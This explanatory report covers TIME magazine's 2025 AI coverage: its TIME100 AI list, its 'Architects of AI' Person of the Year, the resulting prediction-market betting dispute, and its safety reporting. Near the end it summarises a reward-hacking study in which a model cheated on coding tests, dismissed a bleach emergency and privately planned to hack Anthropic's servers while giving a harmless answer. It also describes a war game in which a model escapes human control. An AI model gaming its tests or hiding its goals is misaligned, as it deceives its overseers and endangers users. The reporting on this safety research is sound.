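# TIME magazine's AI coverage in 2025: the TIME100 AI list and "The Architects of AI"

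## How did TIME choose its 100 people in AI for 2025, and who were they?

TIME is an American news magazine founded in 1923. Marc Benioff, a co-founder of the software company Salesforce, and Lynne Benioff bought it in 2018 for $190 million as a personal investment, separate from Salesforce. Since 1927 the magazine's editors have chosen a Person of the Year, the person, group or idea that most affected the news, for good or ill. They have also published the TIME100, a yearly list of the world's 100 most influential people, since 2004, and they added a version for AI, the TIME100 AI, in September 2023. TIME published the third TIME100 AI on 28 August 2025. That December it named "The Architects of AI", a collective title for the people who built the technology, its Person of the Year.

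TIME chooses people for both its AI list and Person of the Year for their influence, not as a reward for good conduct. The German broadcaster DW noted in December that earlier Persons of the Year include Joseph Stalin and Adolf Hitler. TIME's editor in chief, Jacobs (2023), in *From the Editor*, explained the first AI list by saying that people are behind every advance in machine learning, and that "reporting on people and influence is what TIME does best". So the 2025 list includes both Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after falling in love with a chatbot made by Character.AI.

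Employers still treat a place on the list as an honour. In 2025, universities including Harvard and Tec de Monterrey published notices about their professors' inclusion. When the following year's list was published, company announcements were on newswires by lunchtime the same day, according to the website The State of AI (2026).

### How the editors worked

TIME (2025) wrote in its press release that editors and reporters spent months researching candidates and asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for recommendations. Climate Change AI (2025), a non-profit whose co-founder Priya Donti made the list, adds that the staff also reviewed the year's main AI stories. Ayesha Javed was the lead editor. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (TIME, 2025) credits six other editors and eleven reporters, who together wrote most of the short profiles. Neither the press release nor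 the editor's letter mentions scores, a vote or a fixed test of influence, so the list is best read as one newsroom's judgement, informed by outside advice.

The State of AI argues, about the 2026 edition, that a list based on recommendations from established people in a field partly reflects whom the field would like to see recognised. The objection also applies to the 2025 list, because TIME used the same procedure. It probably applies more to the choice between one chief executive and another than to the list as a whole, since industry leaders seem unlikely to have recommended Garcia, who was suing an AI company.

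The issue, dated 8 September, had an abstract cover by the artist Refik Anadol, who was also an honoree. TIME gave Anadol more than 5,000 of its old covers, which his AI system used to produce a new image. TIME also ran long interviews with four honorees alongside the list: Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, the actor and film-company founder Natasha Lyonne, OpenAI's head of model behaviour Joanne Jang, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

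*How We Chose the TIME100 AI 2025*, the letter that introduced the issue, presents competition for talent as the theme of the year (Jacobs, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other heads of large technology firms had reportedly offered individual researchers nine-figure deals, and Jacobs compared the market to free agency in professional basketball. Two of Zuckerberg's hires, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, share an entry on the list. The letter also discusses investment in computer-processing equipment, which was growing at nearly four times the rate of GDP. Jacobs presented many honorees as the people deciding how to spend that money, including Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission.

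### Who was on it

TIME sorted the honorees into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. These labels are loose, so a count by kind of work is more informative. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader in 2025, and Russell was a Thinker in 2023 and a Shaper in 2025.

All 23 entries under Leaders are for people who run companies or hold senior posts in them. Seven entries are for people at companies that build large AI models: Altman and Fidji Simo of OpenAI, Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, the Wang and Friedman pair, and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Four are from the chip industry: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, C.C. Wei of the manufacturer TSMC, Rene Haas of Arm and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei could be counted as a fifth. Others control things that AI companies need or want, such as Steve Huffman, whose site Reddit holds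 a vast store of human conversation. The list also includes Adam Evans, who ran AI at Salesforce, which is at least awkward because Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-owns TIME.

The 24 Innovators are more mixed, though 16 of them also work for or founded companies. These include Brandon Tseng, whose firm Shield AI makes autonomous military aircraft, and Mati Staniszewski of the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs. Six come from universities, research organisations and non-profits, including Donti, who works on AI for climate and energy, Denise Herzing, who studies dolphin communication, and Ana Helena Ulbrich, co-founder of the Brazilian hospital-safety group NoHarm. The other two, Anadol and the music producer Rick Rubin, are included as artists. Of the 47 entries for Leaders and Innovators, 39 went to people in business.

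The remaining 53 entries, the Shapers and Thinkers, are a different mix, though they still include people in business. The Shapers include Russell, the investor Peter Thiel, and Fei-Fei Li, who holds a post at Stanford and runs the start-up World Labs. According to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV listed in Time magazine's 'Most Influential People'* (2025), there were 25 Thinkers, including the Pope. Cynthia Breazeal, who directs a programme on AI education at MIT, and Paola Ricaurte Quijano of Tec de Monterrey in Mexico were also Thinkers. Irais (2025), writing for Tec de Monterrey, describes the category as one for people who question the technology industry, which fits Ricaurte Quijano better than some of the others. The list also includes Regina Barzilay of MIT and the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, whom Harvard's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list of 100 Most Influential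 People* (2025) credits with leadership in data privacy.

The list included several government officials. Besides Sacks and Virkkunen, there were Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Oliver Ilott, head of the British institute that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. TIME credited Virkkunen and Chappaz at least as much for promoting AI as for restraining it. Virkkunen works for the body behind the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law from a major power, but *The Europeans who made Time magazine's most influential people in AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that TIME praised her for a plan to build large-scale data infrastructure, spread AI to other sectors and simplify regulation, and for getting AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice. TIME credited Chappaz with setting up a national institute for AI evaluation and safety, and with a programme to bring AI into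 the whole French economy by 2030.

Liang's profile shows the editors weighing influence differently, with the story people told about DeepSeek's R1 model mattering perhaps as much as the model itself. The model, reportedly a cheaper rival to OpenAI's, came out in January. TIME noted that Liang was one of nine people invited to address a closed meeting with China's premier that month, and argued that the timing helped create a "powerful narrative" of China matching America's best with a fraction of the computing power.

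### The warning voices

Jacobs wrote that warnings about AI had grown louder as the technology spread, and named three honorees who represented those warnings: Pope Leo XIV, Chappaz, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on the dangers of advanced AI.

In his profile of Pope Leo XIV, Andrew Chow wrote that Leo took the name "in part to meet a revolution: that of AI" (quoted in America Magazine, 2025). The model was Leo XIII, who in the late nineteenth century attacked an industrial economy that turned workers into commodities. Catholic Online's *Pope Leo XIV Named Among TIME100 AI Leaders of 2025* (2025) reports the Pope's fears that people will use AI for "selfish gain at the expense of others" or to stir up conflict. These worries about misuse and human dignity are very different from many safety researchers' concern that humans might lose control of the systems themselves.

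Russell belongs to that second tradition. The 2025 letter cites him mainly on scale, giving his estimate that planned spending on AI could be 25 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. TIME's 2023 profile is more informative about the risk itself. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), from the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, quotes the profile as saying that he felt more optimistic than a decade before. More than 30,000 people had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he thought that this and other expressions of concern had made governments receptive to the message that they needed to act on safety. By 2025 Russell had co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and TIME chose him to give the first toast at its October dinner for honorees in San Francisco. The dinner's sponsors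 included Cognizant and Qualcomm, whose chief executives were both on the list.

### Compared with 2023, 2024 and 2026

The first list, in 2023, had a largely similar mix of people. The Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune reported that the Leaders included Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The list also included the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, the singer Grimes, and Sneha Revanur, an 18-year-old campaigner for AI regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was listed as a Shaper.

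TIME replaces most of the names on its list each year. Wu (2024) counted 91 newcomers in the second edition. Jacobs counted 16 returning honorees in 2025, so turnover was slightly lower, as one would expect with two earlier lists to draw from. The balance between categories changed more. The 2024 totals below are also from Wu, and the other figures are counts of entries on TIME's own lists, where two or three people sometimes share an entry.

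| List | Leaders | Innovators | Shapers and Thinkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| 2025 | 23 | 24 | 53 |
| 2026 | 23 | 24 | 48 |

Some of the growth in Leaders is relabelling. Amodei, Huffman and Friedman were all Shapers in 2024. But the category also became more commercial. In 2024 TIME had counted among its Leaders Zhuang Rongwen, the director of China's internet regulator, and Cari Tuna, the president of the foundation Open Philanthropy. No regulator or philanthropist had a place among the Leaders of 2025. (TIME disclosed in 2024 that two of its reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, had joined through a fellowship that Open Philanthropy mainly funded, and said that it kept its editorial independence.)

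The other change concerns safety researchers. In 2024 TIME named at least eleven people who worked on AI safety or for a government safety institute. Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell were at Anthropic. Beth Barnes ran METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own. Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Matt Clifford had roles at the British institute, and Elizabeth Kelly led the American one. The others were Katja Grace, who studied the future course of AI; Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team; and Bengio.

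The comparable names for 2025 are Russell, Bengio and Ilott, though there may be others. Jacobs's figure of 16 returning honorees includes Altman, Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Wei, Son, Huffman, Friedman, Bengio, Russell and Li. That leaves at most five places for everyone else from the first two lists, so at least five of the other ten safety people from 2024 did not return. This is weak evidence that TIME's interests changed, because with turnover this high, most people in any group will drop out after a year, and the returning places went largely to the heads of very large companies.

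The same caution helps with the fourth list, which TIME published on 27 August 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026), found it inexplicable that the list left out Huang, who had been on every earlier one, and that Nvidia's only honoree was Josh Parker, its head of sustainability. Lisa Su, who runs the rival chip company AMD, was missing too. *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (Вильтовский, 2026), on the Russian site Lifehacker, adds that Zuckerberg and Son were absent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面* (2026), reports that Liang Wenfeng, Ren and Wei were no longer on the list either. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) includes Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, among the Leaders. Hassabis was a Leader in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025 or 2026.

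Вильтовский reads the omissions as a shift of attention from suppliers of computing power to people who build applications. The list doesn't support this, since the 2026 Leaders include Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Liang Mong Song of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. A simpler explanation is that TIME wanted new names. The line under the headline of *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) refers to "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". But this can't be the full explanation, because Altman, Musk and Amodei all kept their places.

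Jacobs called the AI landscape of 2026 increasingly "explosive and divisive", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). The examples included a clash between Amodei and the Pentagon. Chinese companies remained prominent, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba appeared on the cover, though 凤凰网 counted 11 honorees of Chinese descent, down from 13. The critics changed more: The State of AI points out that the sceptics of 2023 were mostly researchers worrying in public, whereas those of 2026 had institutions behind them. Liz Shuler, for example, leads the American union federation AFL-CIO, and A.G. Sulzberger publishes The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders, also on the 2026 list, told TIME, "I think we have to stop the development of superintelligence."

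## Who are "The Architects of AI", and why did TIME choose them?

TIME announced its Person of the Year on 11 December 2025, fifteen weeks after the August list. Most of the reporting is in the cover story, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell, 2025), which Charlie Campbell wrote with Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo. It covers AI's effects on the economy, politics and private life that year, including the harms. Jacobs gives the reasons for the choice in a shorter letter on TIME's website.

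### The argument of Jacobs's letter

Jacobs starts with Donald Trump's inauguration in January, where the heads of American technology companies had prominent places. On the same day, DeepSeek released the model that alarmed investors. The next day, Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison of Oracle appeared at the White House and pledged up to $500 billion for Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States. Jacobs saw these events as a preview of the rest of the year, with its competition between countries, huge sums of money and mixing of public and private interests.

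The second step is about how far and how fast AI spread. "Whatever the question was, AI was the answer," Jacobs wrote. Business leaders could not discuss the future without it, and parents and teachers could not ignore how teenagers were using it. Jacobs mentioned progress on communicating with whales, a solution to a 30-year-old mathematical problem, and hurricane predictions that beat traditional models. He also cited a study that found AI's capabilities doubled nearly twice a year.

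Jacobs calls the speed of adoption unprecedented but gives no figure for it. In the letter, Jacobs supports the claim with Jensen Huang's remark that every company uses AI, which is weak evidence because Huang sells the chips. Campbell and colleagues report that ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population, after its usage more than doubled. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend a combined $370 billion in 2025 on data centres and other AI infrastructure.

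Jacobs then concedes that AI systems use a lot of energy, jobs are disappearing, misinformation is spreading, and large cyberattacks no longer need a human to run them. Jacobs also writes that a handful of business leaders hold more power than any such group since the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of great American industrial fortunes. Jacobs expects both greater inequality and significant advances, and notes growing fears of a financial bubble now that so much of the world economy depends on AI companies.

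None of this counts against a choice based on influence. The point about concentrated power supports naming people, because if a few executives decide how the technology develops, they are plausibly the ones who most affected the news. Jacobs does not make this argument, though it seems better than the ones in the letter.

Jacobs argues briefly that Person of the Year directs attention to the people who shape our lives, that nobody had more impact in 2025 than "the individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI", and that humanity will determine where AI goes next. The last point repeats the theme of the first AI list in 2023. Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI as its 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) says TIME deliberately chose people over the technology, although it had some precedent for choosing a technology instead.

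Two passages in the letter fit the choice less well. Jacobs writes that "our work has trained it", meaning that AI models learned from material that ordinary people produced, which would spread the credit far beyond the builders. Near the end, Jacobs says that TIME is recognising "a force that has dominated the year's headlines", which describes AI better than a person such as the chief executive of AMD.

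### The precedents of 1982 and 2006

Jacobs presents the choice as the third in a series about the technology of the past half-century. The first was the personal computer, which TIME named "Machine of the Year" in 1982 (The Daily Beast, *Gamblers Bet Trump Will Lose His Person of the Year Crown*). The second was "You" in 2006, with a mirror on the cover. "You" referred to the people filling sites like MySpace and YouTube with their own material (Tangermann, *Please Enjoy Laughing at the Prediction Markets, in Full Meltdown*).

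In 1982 the editors chose the computer over an obvious human candidate, Steve Jobs of Apple. Jacobs mentions that books and a film later covered the drama around this decision. In 2025 TIME honoured the people behind AI rather than the technology itself. Tradition did not require TIME to choose people, since the magazine had also named the endangered Earth in 1988.

TIME's 2006 choice, "You", honoured millions of unnamed users, whereas its 2025 choice honoured the suppliers of AI. A choice like the 2006 one would have gone to everyone typing questions into ChatGPT, or to everyone whose writing had trained it. Tangermann mentions a closer precedent that Jacobs leaves out, TIME's 1960 choice of "US scientists", who were also a group defined by their work.

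Jacobs says hindsight has shown the choices of 1982 and 2006 to be prescient. That seems fair, but the award's own standard is influence on the news of a single year. By that standard, the case for 2025 rests on January's events, the spending and the adoption figures, and it would hold even if the boom turned out to be a bubble.

### The two covers and the eight people on them

TIME commissioned two covers, which its creative director describes in *The Story Behind TIME's 2025 Person of the Year Covers* (TIME, 2025). One is a digital painting of eight technology leaders sitting on a steel beam high above a city. Jason Seiler, who had painted Pope Francis for the 2013 award and Joe Biden and Kamala Harris for 2020, spent more than a week on it. The painting copies "Lunch Atop a Skyscraper", a 1932 photograph of construction workers sitting on a beam 800 feet up during the building of New York's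 RCA tower. According to Hyperallergic's *TIME's "Person of the Year" Swaps Construction Workers for Tech Billionaires*, Seiler's version provoked more anger than the choice of Person of the Year.

The London illustrator Peter Crowther made the other cover, which shows the letters "AI" as an enormous building site. He based the design on the insides of computer chips and wrapped it in scaffolding, which the creative director calls "seemingly permanent", like the unfinished state of the industry. Eight key figures are hidden among the workers, presumably the same eight, though the article doesn't name them.

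The creative director also spent days generating trial images with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, and came to see AI as a useful tool, like a brush or a lens. Crowther was less keen, and said of people who only write prompts, "Ordering a meal does not make you a chef." TIME printed some of the trial images inside the magazine but gave both covers to the human artists. Its August issue, by contrast, had an AI-generated cover by Anadol.

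Arquitectura Viva's *TIME magazine names AI architects its Person of the Year* (2025) lists the people in Seiler's painting in order. Six of the eight had been on TIME's August list.

| On the beam, left to right | Post in December 2025 | TIME100 AI, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Leader |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of the chip company AMD | Not on the list |
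| Elon Musk | Chief executive of xAI | Leader |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Leader |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Leader |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Not on the list |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Leader |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and chief executive of World Labs | Shaper |

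Su and Hassabis were not new to the field in December. Su had run AMD since 2014, and in that time its share price rose from around $3 to about $221, according to an Associated Press profile in Newsday. Both were absent from the August list, probably more because of its high turnover than because their importance had changed by December.

### Who else is an architect?

TIME never published a list of members. Its creative director wrote that the painting shows "some of the architects", so the group is larger than the eight people on the beam, but neither the letter nor the cover story defines who else belongs to it. Jacobs's phrase about those who imagined, designed and built AI would, taken literally, include thousands of researchers and engineers, but all eight people on the beam ran a company or, in Hassabis's case, a company's AI lab.

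The painting also doesn't closely match the letter's account of the year. Of the three men who announced Stargate, only Altman appears in the painting. It includes nobody from a Chinese company, not even Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model is one of the first things Jacobs mentions.

The cover story also features Son, Robin Li and Peng Zhihui, who are not in the painting. Campbell and colleagues interviewed Son in his Tokyo office, and they name him with Huang and Altman among the "AI titans" responsible for the speed of development. They also report at length on Li, who runs the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Peng, who co-founded the Shanghai robotics company AgiBot.

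Son and Robin Li have the better claim to be counted among the Architects. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reproduces a video that TIME posted on the day of the announcement. In it, the magazine introduced Huang, Robin Li and Son with the remark that "the architects of AI are also its biggest users", which comes close to naming them as Architects. Son's inclusion also stretches the definition, since his main contribution is money. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make the present systems possible, would fit "imagined, designed, and built" at least as well.

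It is less clear whether TIME considered Peng an architect. The story includes a portrait of him, but that isn't proof, because it also includes portraits of a 15-year-old student who uses AI to invent characters and of the parents of a boy who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT.

Other publications had to decide for themselves who the Architects were. Electronic Specifier's *Who is TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) lists the people on the beam as TIME's eight Persons of the Year. TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year* (2026) is vaguer, describing the group as Altman "and several others".

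### The betting dispute

Who belonged to "The Architects of AI" mattered most to people who had bet on the answer. Lockwood (2026), in *The limits of prediction markets*, puts the stakes at $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on its rival Kalshi. Users of these prediction markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 54 cents implies a chance of roughly 54%.

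AI itself was the favourite for Person of the Year in prediction markets. On 2 December, Polymarket's prices implied a 39% chance for AI, 27% for Huang, 11% for Pope Leo XIV and 7% for Trump, according to Axios' *This is Polymarket's prediction for Time's "Person" of the Year* (2025). A contract on "AI" later cost 54 cents at the brokerage Robinhood, according to its page *TIME's Person of the Year for 2025*. By the time of the announcement, people had bet more than $6 million on "AI" at Polymarket alone, 404 Media reported in *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*.

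All of those "AI" bets lost. Fast Company's *Kalshi users are in an uproar over their Time 'Person of the Year' bets* reports that both platforms reasoned that the people and companies who build AI are not AI. The losers replied that "AI" was in the title. They could also point to Crowther's cover, which, as Kotaku noted, showed "AI" in massive letters and the full title only in a corner.

The contract terms Kalshi published beforehand address most of this. A winner had to be explicitly named, or be a person who appeared on a relevant cover and had a connection with the winning group. A technology could not qualify by being pictured on the cover, even in large letters. The terms also say that a bet on "AI" would lose if ChatGPT won, because the two are related but not synonymous.

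The losing side's best argument probably rests on a different clause. Kalshi promised to use the simplest reasonable meaning for titles that point to no specific person or organisation. Its example was that "the Me Too movement" would have won in 2017, when TIME chose "The Silence Breakers". By the same reasoning, perhaps a bet on a technology could win when TIME honoured its makers. But Kalshi's ruling looks right under its own rules, because AI does not consist of Altman and Huang in the way that a movement consists of its members.

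Bets on individuals had opposite results on the two platforms. Under Kalshi's rule about covers, bets on Musk, Huang or Altman won. Prediction Hunt, which records market prices, shows all three closing at 99 cents on Kalshi and "Artificial Intelligence" at 1 cent. Kalshi's terms included the similar example of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered journalist, who would have counted as a winner in 2018, when TIME chose "The Guardians" and put him on a cover.

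Polymarket settled its market on the person or thing TIME named, "not what is depicted on the cover", according to a Polymarket note that Fast Company quotes. Under its rules, for example, a bet on Trump would win if TIME chose "Donald Trump and the MAGA movement" but lose if TIME chose only "The MAGA movement", even with Trump's picture on the cover. "The Architects of AI" named no individual, so Polymarket paid those who had bet on "Other", the option for any person or thing not on its list. Accrue's *Will another person/thing be TIME's Person of the Year for 2025* records that this option resolved to "Yes".

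Manifold's play-money market, *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year*, resolved in a third way. It closed trading when the result seemed to have leaked, so that users could wait and see what would be fairest. It then gave 51% of the payout to "Other" and 12% each to Altman, Huang, Hassabis and Musk.

Lockwood, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, concludes that prediction markets cannot do without human judgement. Many of the events people bet on are "social facts", which exist because of how people act and are open to more than one interpretation. Lockwood compares these markets with credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. When Greece changed the terms of its debt in 2012, a financial industry committee had to decide whether that counted as a default-like event. Polymarket settles disputed bets by a vote among holders of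 a digital token, while Kalshi has no formal procedure for disputes. A co-founder of Kalshi has called such markets "truth machines", but Lockwood considers a truth machine without subjective judgement an empty promise.

The essay's conclusion is sound, but the dispute illustrates it slightly differently than the essay suggests. Lockwood is right that no one anticipated TIME's exact phrasing, but both platforms had anticipated this kind of title and written rules for it. They disagreed because they had made different decisions in advance about whether a face on a cover counts, so much of the human judgement came before the event.

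Polymarket has since changed its rules. Struct's *TIME Person of the Year 2026* reproduces the rules for the 2026 award, which count a person who appears on an official cover and has a direct connection with the winning group. They also state that a bet on Altman would have won in 2025. Kalshi kept its rules, as Solflare's *TIME's Person of the Year for 2026* shows. Both platforms would now treat the eight people on the beam as winners, but a bet on Son or Robin Li would still lose.

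## What did TIME report in 2025 about AI safety, AI companies and policy?

TIME technology correspondents Billy Perrigo and Andrew Chow co-wrote the December cover story. They also write *In the Loop*, a twice-weekly TIME newsletter. In its introduction, they describe their job as finding the truth among people who expect utopia, people who expect catastrophe and people who think AI is a bubble. Perrigo was the first to reveal that OpenAI used low-paid Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, and Chow has covered the effects of data centres on nearby communities. Their colleague Harry Booth reported from London, and another colleague, Tharin Pillay, researched the graphics for the cover story.

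Three of the articles below were exclusives, for which researchers, a company or campaigners gave TIME early access. This is ordinary practice, but it gave TIME's sources some influence over which safety stories it broke.

### Biological weapons and voluntary promises

On 22 April TIME published Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the first report of a test on which AI models beat virologists at practical laboratory problems. Researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, made the test together with others from UFABC, a university in Brazil, the MIT Media Lab and the Center for AI Safety. They wanted to measure knowledge that scientists pass on in person and that nobody could simply look up. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. Virologists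 with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions within their specialties. The virologists had internet access, so the comparison seems fair to them. But o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, and the test doesn't show that a novice with good written advice could do the laboratory work. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the study's authors, told Chow that lack of expertise was a major reason why past attempts at bioweapons failed. The test suggests that AI could weaken that obstacle, but it didn't measure by how much.

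The researchers had sent their results to the main AI companies months earlier, and Chow asked what the companies had done about them. OpenAI said its safeguards had caught 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand-hour exercise. Musk's xAI had said in a published framework that it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards. Anthropic had reported its models' scores without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months, and suggested giving only trusted users, such as university biologists, access to unfiltered models. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought self-regulation was not enough and wanted compulsory testing before release.

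A month later, on 22 May, Perrigo (2025) reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic had released under its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards. These are for models that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 pledge not to release certain models until the company had measures to contain their dangers. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, TIME published the article before Anthropic had announced the model, then temporarily removed it.

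Anthropic's evidence came from "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model without safeguards helps a novice plan a bioweapon, compared with Google search or older models. Biosecurity experts graded the results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and older models. The article gives no figure, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect. Kaplan said Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but he did not claim that it was.

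The safeguards overlap, so one can catch what another misses. Separate AI systems scan prompts and answers for the long chains of questions that someone building a weapon might ask. Anthropic removes users who keep trying to get around the model's restrictions. It paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a single prompt that disabled all the restrictions. It also strengthened its defences against theft of the model, though it still considered itself vulnerable to attackers working for a state.

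Perrigo's most important point was that Anthropic wrote the policy, judges its own compliance and can change the rules when it likes. Kaplan defended this arrangement by arguing that a company that restrains itself without losing money will encourage others to do the same. Perrigo noted that Anthropic had kept to the policy so far, but that critics expected such promises to fail when competition became most intense.

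Booth reported on 29 August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of violating an international pledge. They made the accusation in a letter that the campaign group PauseAI shared with TIME before publishing it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) covered the letter for Fortune the same day. Google and other companies had promised at a 2024 summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outside bodies took part in testing.

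Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A Google executive said this was because the release was "experimental", although the company had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published an eight-page document with a brief section on safety 22 days after the release, and a 17-page account of its safety tests on 28 April. It told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

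The lawmakers asked Google to set a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the pledge had no clear deadline, so the accusation of lateness is debatable. Their complaint about outside testers is stronger, because the pledge directly covered outside testing and Google's April document did not name the testers. Other companies also released products before their safety reports. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which came out in July.

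### A study of students and a study of a model

*ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025), published on 17 June, described a study in which researchers at MIT's Media Lab divided 54 adults from the Boston area into three groups. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with Google's search engine and one with no help, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the lowest brain engagement. By the third essay, many of its members were letting the chatbot do almost all the work, and two English teachers called the group's essays largely "soulless".

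The researchers then had participants rewrite one of their essays under the opposite condition. Those who had used ChatGPT now worked without it, and remembered little of what they had written. Those who had started without help now used ChatGPT, and their brain connectivity increased. This suggests that AI may do less harm to someone who has already thought about a subject.

TIME's headline overstated the evidence. The study split only 54 people into three groups, and lower brain activity during a task does not show a lasting loss of ability. Chow did report the small sample and the lack of peer review. The lead author, Nataliya Kosmyna, said she had not waited for review because she feared that a policymaker would soon propose "GPT kindergarten". TIME corrected the article on 23 June, removing a paragraph that misdescribed how the paper referred to the version of ChatGPT.

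In November, TIME covered a study of "reward hacking", in which an AI model finds a way to pass a test without doing the task. Twenty-one researchers from Anthropic, the safety non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere released the study on 21 November, according to CyberScoop. TIME reported that the researchers trained a model in the same coding environment that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7, which it had already released. The environment contained loopholes that they had overlooked the first time. The model exploited them, and the training process rewarded it for doing so.

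The model then misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding. When a user said their sister had drunk bleach and asked for help, the model replied that it was no big deal. When someone asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack into Anthropic's servers, then gave a harmless answer. The researchers' explanation is that the rest of its training had taught the model that cheating was wrong, so rewarding it for cheating seems to have taught it that misbehaviour in general was good.

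As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environment. The model still cheated at the coding tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, presumably because cheating with permission did not teach it to misbehave more broadly.

Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, told TIME that researchers often adjust such experiments until they get a harmful result. This experiment used a real training environment, which partly answers that objection. But Evan Hubinger, a co-author, conceded that the model found and used the loopholes to an unrealistic degree. TIME's article gives striking examples without saying how often they occurred, so it is much better evidence that this behavior can happen than of how likely it is.

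### The war game in Paris

*Beyond human control* (Perrigo, 2025), a long article on international competition, appeared in the issue dated 8 September with the TIME100 AI. Perrigo watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play a simulation called Intelligence Rising. The players compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. In the game's 2026, the American team blocks all chip exports to China, which raises the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. In 2027, one team releases a powerful model without knowing whether it is safe. The model improves itself, escapes human control and wipes out humanity.

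The game is worth little as a forecast because the non-profit that runs it employs researchers who expect AGI soon and think it very dangerous, and they built those assumptions into the rules. The online version, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, acknowledges this. The game is more useful as an illustration of a trap. Because the teams distrusted one another, each spent its resources on more capable AI and almost nothing on safety.

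Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told TIME in an interview that he had started a classified planning process for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out how the United States and China might act. He called catastrophe from uncontrolled AI "a distinct possibility". He saw no contradiction between safety and winning the race, because a victory would be worthless if the technology worked against its makers.

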